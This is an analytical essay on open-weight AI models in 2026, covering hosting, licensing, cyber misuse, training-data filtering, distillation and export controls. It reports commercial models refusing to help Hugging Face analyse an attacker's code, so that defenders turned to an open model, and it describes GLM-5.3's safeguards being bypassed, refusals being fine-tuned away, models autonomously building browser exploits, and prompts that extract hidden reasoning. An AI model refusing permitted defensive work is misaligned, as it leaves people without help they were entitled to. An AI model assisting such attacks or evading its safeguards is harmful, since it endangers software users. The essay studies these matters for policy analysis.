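Most people who use K3 don't download it but send requests to a company that runs it, as they would with a closed model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports at least ten providers by late summer, many of them running the model on their own chips instead of passing requests on to Moonshot. Featherless sells plans from $25 a month. At Moonshot's price, a 10,000-token answer costs about 15 cents, so occasional users face almost no hardware barrier.

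Hosts also gain some control over their customers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and giving people access to it, which also takes hardware, software and skill. It notes that a host can monitor requests, limit how many a customer sends, and block customers who misuse the model. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using Kimi models or their output to build competing AI systems.

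This control is weaker than Anthropic's over Claude. A customer banned by one K3 host can try nine others, while a customer banned by Anthropic can get Claude only from Anthropic's partners. Hosts also differ in how they monitor use. Featherless advertises that it doesn't log prompts or answers, which appeals to customers with confidential data but also to those who want to hide misuse. A customer who rents bare chips and installs K3 on them decides what to log. The owner of the chips can switch them off but knows much less than a host could about how they are being used.

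A government that wanted to restrict K3 would therefore have to deal with all the large hosts at once. This is feasible because they are registered companies with a lot of expensive equipment. Doing so would stop most casual users and make mass use very difficult, but it wouldn't stop a determined group with a few tens of thousands of dollars and a copy of the weights.

### What the licence controls

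Moonshot's K3 licence also restricts companies that host the model. The licence for its earlier model, K2, only required very large products to display the name "Kimi K2". Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million from all sources over any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

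In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage. Wallstreetcn adds that some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements, and that the large ones hadn't settled how to audit the tokens they sold or what usage data Moonshot would receive. It also notes that the hosts charged similar prices despite their different costs, but it found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the prices.

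The big cloud companies could download the weights as easily as anyone else, and it isn't settled whether copyright covers weights. They were negotiating anyway, presumably because they have more to lose from a dispute than they would save by not paying. So far the licence looks like a workable way to collect money from large companies. But it does little to control what people do with K3, and a company that runs the model only for its own staff doesn't need the separate agreement.

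### Will the barrier last?

The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability has been falling quickly. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues compared four of the highest-scoring language models on a Stanford leaderboard. GPT-4 was priced at $30 per million output tokens and the newer DeepSeek V3 at $1.10. DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin, but a gap that large probably reflects a lower running cost. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones, such as an 8-billion-weight imitation of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 that runs on a personal computer. In the forum discussion about used servers, one user reported running a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller model than K3, at about 30 tokens per second on two old gaming cards.

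Better software can also make existing weights cheaper to run, as llama.cpp did for LLaMA. The small model that guesses upcoming tokens for K3 came out on the same day as the weights and tripled the speed for a single user. An independent programmer sped up part of K3's attention code, and vLLM's developers adopted the change after about a day of testing.

But the best open models have been getting bigger. K3's predecessor, K2.6, had 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion were active, and ran on eight H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. K3 needs 16 H200s. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* recommends a compressed version of 350 GB, while the equivalent version of K3 is 861 GB. People who always want the best open model have therefore needed more hardware.

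Newer models also use more tokens for each task. K3 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, which users can set to low, high or maximum effort but can't turn off. Moonshot reports its test scores at maximum effort. If a hard problem takes 10,000 tokens, vLLM's 16 GB300s need about a minute and a half without the guessing model, while the server with ordinary memory needs about 40 minutes. A small model that matches an older, larger one only by reasoning for ten times as long may be no cheaper to run.

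Hardware doesn't always get cheaper, either. Several forum users complained about the price of server memory, and the user who suggested DGX Sparks said their price was still rising.

The cost of running K3 will probably fall over the next few years, because the file will stay the same size while chips gain memory and programmers improve the software. Anyone who stores a copy today can wait to run it until then. The newest open model is likely to remain expensive to run for longer, because developers keep using better hardware to build larger models that reason for longer. A policy that relies on the cost of hardware to keep most people from using a dangerous ability therefore only delays their access, for an uncertain length of time.

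In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. He also recalls why he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to publish its work. They didn't yet know how much computing power AI would need, and assumed it would take the form of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who obtained one become a leading AI laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening, because people with an open model can use it but not improve on it.

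To run at a good speed, Kimi K3 needs a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. An algorithm of a few pages would have been more like PGP, which ran on the computers people already had. People can still improve on K3, since they can fine-tune and merge open models, but few can afford to train a much better successor.

K3 strongly supports the claim that once an outsider has a copy, more copies cost almost nothing. It only partly supports the claim that a wanted file spreads widely, because many companies host K3 but most people who use it don't have the file. K3 is evidence against the claim that whoever holds a copy can use it, because an ordinary computer can't run K3 and large-scale use takes millions of dollars. The licence is evidence against the claim that legal limits on distribution fail, at least for large hosts, though it hardly affects private users. K3 doesn't test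 the claim that nobody can recall a file, since Moonshot hasn't tried to withdraw it. It also doesn't test the claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it, because the costs of running K3 don't show how much an agent does without further instructions once somebody has started it.

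## GLM and Kimi K3.1: misuse, safeguards and recall after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

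### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor the copies other people run, close the accounts of those who misuse them, filter out dangerous requests and answers, or correct a fault in every copy at once.

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, tried to prepare for this in August 2026. It had trained its new model, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws in software, and the model was so good at it that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model during that time. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

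Screening and monitoring work only on the computers that run them, so someone who downloads the weights can use the model without them. The training to refuse is part of the weights, but users can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open text models that people have altered to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious.

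Many users won't need to retrain the model. In Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison favors Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but hackers also seem to find GLM's safeguards easy to bypass. In *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get the previous model, GLM-5.2, to help with hacking.

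### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes the source code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before it ships the version that contains them. It labels the fixes as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can work out which flaw a fix closes and attack people using the current version. Few attackers had the time and skill to do this before the update arrived.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead, as described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). An exploit is a program or file that takes advantage of a security flaw. The model was given a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day Mozilla released that version. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would send the attacker a file from the computer of anyone who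 opened it. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the model got one instruction, to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet, and then worked without help.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The low price depends on a lot of preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never broke in, although Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the model must have found itself. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, and the fix in Firefox 159 should make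 similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Epoch paid hosting companies for access to the model, and none of them, including Z.ai, refused a request or intervened, so Epoch didn't have to run the model privately to avoid its safeguards. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could say the same. Hosts can cut off customers, but that offers little protection if they don't recognise an attack.

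### What attackers are doing

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, which security teams originally used to test their own defences, let a model carry out an attack step by step. The resellers sell access to models that stay on a developer's or host's computers.

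The NCSC didn't say how many of the attackers used open models and how many used resold access. Some of those who used open models might have bought resold access if no open model had been available. But developers can at least close the resold accounts they discover.

The attacks were also less advanced than Epoch's. The NCSC said that the attackers used familiar tools to exploit familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. This fits Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds most cybercriminals back, and that a private AI agent could change their business by helping with many tasks at once.

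### When the safeguards stop the defenders

*America Should Out-Open China*, by Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency, reports that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in to its servers by an AI agent in July 2026. The models would not process the attacker's commands and malicious code, so Hugging Face completed the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This also meant that it didn't have to send stolen passwords or attack data to another company. Coin Center compares the refusals to the Clipper chip, which used encryption that the government could open. Criminals would have avoided the chip, so its weakness would have affected only law-abiding users. Coin Center argues that safeguards that restrict defenders but not attackers are similarly "friendly fire".

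Developers of closed models can partly solve this by vetting customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both let registered organisations use their most capable models for security work. A company under attack would probably need to have registered beforehand. Vetting also doesn't help a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines, because it needs the weights to do that.

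### EternalBlue and the value of an old copy

EternalBlue was the best-known of the NSA hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017, and attackers built it into WannaCry. It exploited a flaw in the way Windows shares files. Nobody could recall the tool, and copies are still easy to find. But Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, so the attack mostly hit computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. Every copy of EternalBlue becomes less useful as more computers get the fix.

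A model that finds flaws doesn't lose its value in this way. Each of Epoch's exploits was like EternalBlue, since a new version of Firefox could make it useless. But GLM-5.3 could start again on the new version, and it did so successfully six times in under six weeks.

Even so, a model's value to attackers can decline. Developers can use a stronger model to find and fix flaws in their own software, which should leave fewer for a weaker model to detect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, so defenders with early access to closed models get a head start of about that length. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before any comparable open model existed. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)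 quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that programmers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel in one month.

Relying on this has two problems. First, a published fix is a hint to attackers until users install it, so fixing a thousand flaws can create a thousand hints. Ament and colleagues therefore want software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Second, much software has no maintainer, or has owners who never update it. An old model will stay useful for attacking that software for years, as EternalBlue did.

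### Removing the hacking lessons from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If users can train a model's refusals away, a developer might do better to leave the dangerous ability out. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, in which a program rewards the model for completing tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

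Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many it could exploit within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the published version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

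The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, but from a low level. K3.1 Pro still gained 48 percentage points over K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the cuts. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the removed material, probably general programming practice. Someone who can find and repair faults in complicated code already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

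Moonshot also made its cuts late. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 had learned about security in that first stage.

Filtering has worked better in other fields. Casper and colleagues review work by two research groups that filtered dangerous biology out of the data from the start, which greatly reduced what their models knew about it. They also report that filtered open models resist attempts to teach them the harmful material from a few examples. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another group found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, so success evidently depends on the details.

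The results so far suggest that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to change general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, and hasn't worked well for very narrow topics. Casper and colleagues considered it an open question whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on the same knowledge. Moonshot's scores suggest that separating them is difficult, at least when the filtering starts late.

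A gap in knowledge is a stronger safeguard than a refusal, because rewording a request can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. A user would have to supply the missing material and pay to train a model of nearly 3 trillion weights on it. Few hobbyists could afford this, but a government could. Moonshot's scores compare two versions before release, so they don't measure how long a determined user would take to close the gap.

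Moonshot defends the release mainly by arguing that K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models that the public has had for at least three months. It says it doesn't want open models to go beyond what is already possible.

### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations published a letter supporting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hugging Face signed even though an AI agent had just attacked it. Mozilla also signed, and soon afterwards Epoch used an open model to break into Mozilla's browser.

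The letter argues that open models give customers control over their own data, prevent a few companies from dominating AI, and let many researchers look for faults. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. But it concludes that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and adds that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since outsiders can breach them and may not notice their faults.

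Hugging Face's investigation is a good example of the point about defenders. The letter's comparison with open-source software, used to argue that transparency improves security, is weaker. A fix to open-source software protects everyone who installs it. Researchers with a model's weights can run tests that a closed developer might not allow, and they have learned a lot from DeepSeek's R1 this way. But if they find that a model helps criminals, they can't make the criminals install a safer version. Many of the signatories also make money selling chips, hosting models or building products on them, so they benefit from open weights whether or not these improve security.

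Few organisations openly argue for a ban. Writing in Astral Codex Ten in August, Scott Alexander couldn't find anyone who admitted to leading the campaign for one. Anthropic was the most notable company that did not sign the letter. It said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Epoch published its Firefox results less than three months after Alexander's article.

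Some critics worry more that if anyone can host a leading model, competition will push prices down until developers can't pay to train the next one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, warned that open models would lead to "full AI communism", although OpenAI had signed the letter. Coin Center replied that the internet also needed huge investments and ran on free software, and that companies found other ways to profit from it.

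Alexander is neutral about open weights but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He thinks the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun, so campaigners should demand early action only when the first warning would come too late, as it might with a superintelligent AI that hid its intentions. He thinks hacking would give plenty of warning, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then ban open models long before the internet collapsed. He expects much the same with biological weapons, because AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But he admits that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

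But a ban would leave private copies of everything published before it, so the risk of waiting depends on how dangerous those copies still are. The old models should become less dangerous for hacking as defenders fix the flaws those models can find, but they may stay just as dangerous for biology, because people can't patch the human body the way they patch software. Alexander's case is therefore stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, even if both would give a warning.

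Both sides often appeal to added risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. GLM-5.3 added a good deal of risk. Claude Mythos Preview had already built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic, but few people could use it, and Anthropic kept filters on its public models. GLM-5.3 made similar work possible for anyone with $1,000 and some preparation. Kimi K3.1 Pro added much less risk. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash could already solve 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, so K3.1 Pro would have been only about five points ahead even without the cuts.

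Comparing each new model with existing tools is fair to each developer but can miss the combined effect of a series of releases. Once a model is public, it becomes one of the existing tools, and the next developer has to justify only the difference. The best score of an open model on Moonshot's test may have risen from about 33% to 86% in a few months without any developer taking a step that looked reckless. Because nobody can withdraw a release, the standard for comparison can only become more permissive. A developer or government that wants to limit the total risk therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as a level of hacking ability that no open model may exceed.

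These releases strongly support the claim that a file that has spread cannot be recalled, though EternalBlue shows that such a file can become less dangerous. The monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b support the claims that copies cost almost nothing and that a wanted file spreads widely. Epoch's experiment makes it less important that whoever holds a copy can use it, because people can rent a model without holding a copy or owning the hardware. These releases did not test the claim that legal limits on distribution fail, because no government tried to stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing. The claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it was only narrowly true of GLM-5.3. A person started it and chose the target, but it then worked for up to two days without another instruction.

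## Distillation: rebuilding a model's abilities without its file

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro spread because their developers published the weights. The developers of the best closed models keep theirs on guarded computers, yet open models with similar abilities usually appear within months. One reason is distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is a substitute for the teacher rather than a copy, as Linux was for Unix.

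### How a student learns from a teacher

In its simplest form, distillation has four steps:

1. The student's developer collects prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

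If the student assigns probability *p* to the teacher's next token, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 50% and about 0.1 when *p* is 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error across tokens. A student can't predict millions of varied solutions well just by memorising them, so it has to learn some of the method behind them. Its weights still differ from the teacher's, and it may have far fewer of them.

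The student learns only from the teacher's answers, so it mostly doesn't pick up abilities that no prompt calls for. A small student may also lack the capacity to do everything a large teacher can. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because it is especially useful for training other models.

A teacher can also help without giving the student anything to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that developers use strong models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student's work during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has converted a large program into another language without breaking anything. Imitation also makes reinforcement learning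 more effective, because a model learns little from tasks it always fails, and studying a teacher's solutions first helps it succeed more often.

Much distillation is uncontroversial. In testimony to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash. The current dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

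### What it costs

Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At $15 per million, the price of Kimi K3's output, that many tokens would cost between $2.25 million and $6 million. Even a third of this total would be about 8 to 20 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. CNAS overstates this difference when it describes it as "orders of magnitude."

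The developer also has to get the answers without being cut off. CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The developer then needs a good model of its own and the chips and staff to train it.

Distilling a model takes more work than downloading Kimi K3, which can be done in an afternoon. The low cost of copying files explains how a student's abilities spread once its developer publishes the weights, but not how the student acquired them. After publication, anyone can copy the student, and other developers can use it as a teacher without querying the American model.

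### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

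The advisory alleges that the companies avoided detection by sending requests through cloud providers, services that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". If a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that some prompts asked a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to get round the developer's decision to hide that reasoning.

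As evidence, the agencies list the models each company used and the skills it wanted to copy. They say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They don't publish the account records, network logs or training data that would let outsiders check these claims. The agencies may have good reasons to keep this material secret. The American developers had already reported similar campaigns.

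Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2 of December 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away, so Moonshot didn't need to trick anyone to use it.

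The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the missing amount may be small. Even if all 6.4 billion tokens of R1's worked examples had come from an American model, they would have cost less than $100,000 at $15 per million tokens. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to do the research and computing that went into that model.

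None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry gave a longer reply, summarised in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice worldwide, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States took action against Chinese companies.

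This reply defends distillation in general more than it denies that the six companies distilled American models. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete. Some Chinese developers permit distillation, as DeepSeek does with R1, whereas the agencies say the six companies broke the American developers' terms.

### How much of the progress comes from distillation?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The number of queries is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much of their models' ability came from it.

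CNAS also considers distillation important, arguing that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so much in something that didn't work. It cites a Fudan University researcher who has urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts. It also says that China's industry for producing expert training data is less developed, so Chinese developers may need another source.

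Still, CNAS accepts that nobody can yet measure how much distillation contributes. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because science and programming are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers concentrate on skills that people will pay for.

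Lambert is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he writes that distillation helps Chinese companies raise their benchmark scores but is "not a panacea", and that restricting it wouldn't decide whether open models keep up. He gives more weight to the companies' talent, computing power and funding.

Moonshot had about five weeks to collect Claude Fable 5's answers and use them in Kimi K3 before announcing the model on 16 July 2026. Fable 5 was released on about 9 June, according to figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). The first stage of training a model as large as K3 can take months. Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3 in the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work before then, perhaps with help from older Claude and GPT models.

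### How long before an ability can be copied

The lag between closed and open models shows how soon an ability becomes available as a file anyone can copy. It doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone, because open developers also make progress independently.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It used an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests of a model's abilities. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. This rule favors open models,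 and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

A different method finds that open models lag closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't publicly available. For each of 17 benchmarks, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. It then measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

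On public benchmarks, the threshold method gives a lag of four to six months, close to Epoch's, so the choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests, or may have left some test questions in their training data. Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own figure may therefore be too low.

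The private figure could be too high. People who run private tests often use independent hosting companies to keep the questions away from the models' developers, and these hosts sometimes run open models slightly badly, which can lower their scores. OpenAI has also had access to part of one private test, which may have helped closed models reach that test's thresholds earlier. Private tests are still probably the better guide to how a model will handle a new problem, so an estimated lag of four months is likely too short for many practical purposes.

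By Raschka's count, open models were about three months behind on 3 December 2026. The leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Raschka's measure grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model, so it depends partly on the date chosen. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and R1 was 130.

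US government testers at CAISI found a longer lag. Their *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert estimates an even longer lag of 6 to 18 months.

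All these measures count time from a closed model's public release. Developers may have had the ability for some time before that, and they don't release every model.

### Rebuilding gets cheaper without a teacher

Open developers would make progress even if nobody could distil a closed model, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. This algorithmic progress includes better training data, better reinforcement learning and designs such as Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts.

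Epoch's data give an idea of how fast the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 21 trillion trillion calculations, and gives the model a score of 126. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and scored 133 with less than a sixth of the computing. The computing needed therefore fell by nearly two-thirds a year, even for a somewhat better model. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 with about an eleventh of the computing, though Epoch considers its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

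These figures probably overstate algorithmic progress because they include the computing used to train the student model but not the computing used to train any teacher model. If DeepSeek and Moonshot used American models' answers, as the agencies say, part of the apparent gain in efficiency came from work others had paid for.

Algorithmic progress is harder to stop than distillation. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but it can't prevent other researchers from reading published papers or having the same idea. Once rivals know that a model can do something, they also know that the research is worth paying for. This progress makes any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, even while the cost of training the best models rises. CNAS cites a forecast that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, but matching last year's best model costs far less.

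### What a few months are worth

A lag helps defenders only if they can use the closed model and finish their work before the lag ends. Four months gives a browser maker such as Mozilla many chances to fix the security flaws a new model finds, but it does little for a hospital whose equipment never gets updates. Four months might be enough to improve monitoring for a biological weapon, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

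Developers can lengthen the lag by restricting a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This keeps the model's answers from anyone who wants to distil it, but it also prevents everyone else from using the model.

The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a developer would sometimes suspect the wrong people, and ordinary customers would unknowingly get bad answers. A hospital or a programmer could be badly misled, so closing the account seems safer, even if the distiller then opens another one.

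### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

By Raschka's measure, the lag would roughly double without the leading Chinese open models. The best American open model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed models, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon had published Ergo only two days earlier, so the American lag had been longer until then.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing now, the lag would grow until somebody else published a better model. American open developers might also improve more slowly, since some of them learn from Chinese models.

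Such a change is plausible. Alibaba already offers some of its models, such as Qwen3-Max, only over a network. Lambert expects Chinese open developers to run into funding problems soon, with the effects on their models showing three to nine months later. He also expects American open models to regain popularity from early 2027, and thinks that some other country would eventually train and release strong models if the United States banned them. He points out that training a model close to the frontier is cheap compared with running one for many customers. A halt in China would therefore probably lengthen the lag by months, perhaps by more than a year, but is unlikely to make it permanent. The Chinese companies would also keep the abilities they had built and could go on improving their models in private.

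Distillation makes it less important that further copies cost almost nothing once an outsider has one. A rival can spend millions of dollars to reproduce many of a closed model's abilities without a copy, and cheap copying matters only after the rival publishes the result. Distillation also shows that keeping the file secret may protect a lead for only a few months. If the advisory is right, it supports the claim that legal limits on distribution fail, since neither terms of use nor a ban on Chinese customers kept the six companies out. Distillation doesn't test the claims that a wanted file spreads widely and that nobody can recall it, because the teacher's file never leaves its developer. It also doesn't test the claims that whoever holds a copy can use it and that a copy does nothing until a person uses it.

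## The 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days. Critics compared the order with the encryption controls of the 1990s, when the government tried to stop people from copying PGP, but Anthropic had never given its customers a file to copy.

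### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first American export controls on model weights applied to the files themselves. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights were public.

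The exemption made the rule easier to enforce, since officials can't check who downloads a file from a public website. Oddly, it also meant that a developer needed a licence to send certain weights to one foreign company, but not to publish them for anyone to download. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* nevertheless opposed extending the controls to open models. It argued that people would get round them through theft or intermediaries, and favoured having developers assess each model's risks before deciding how to release it.

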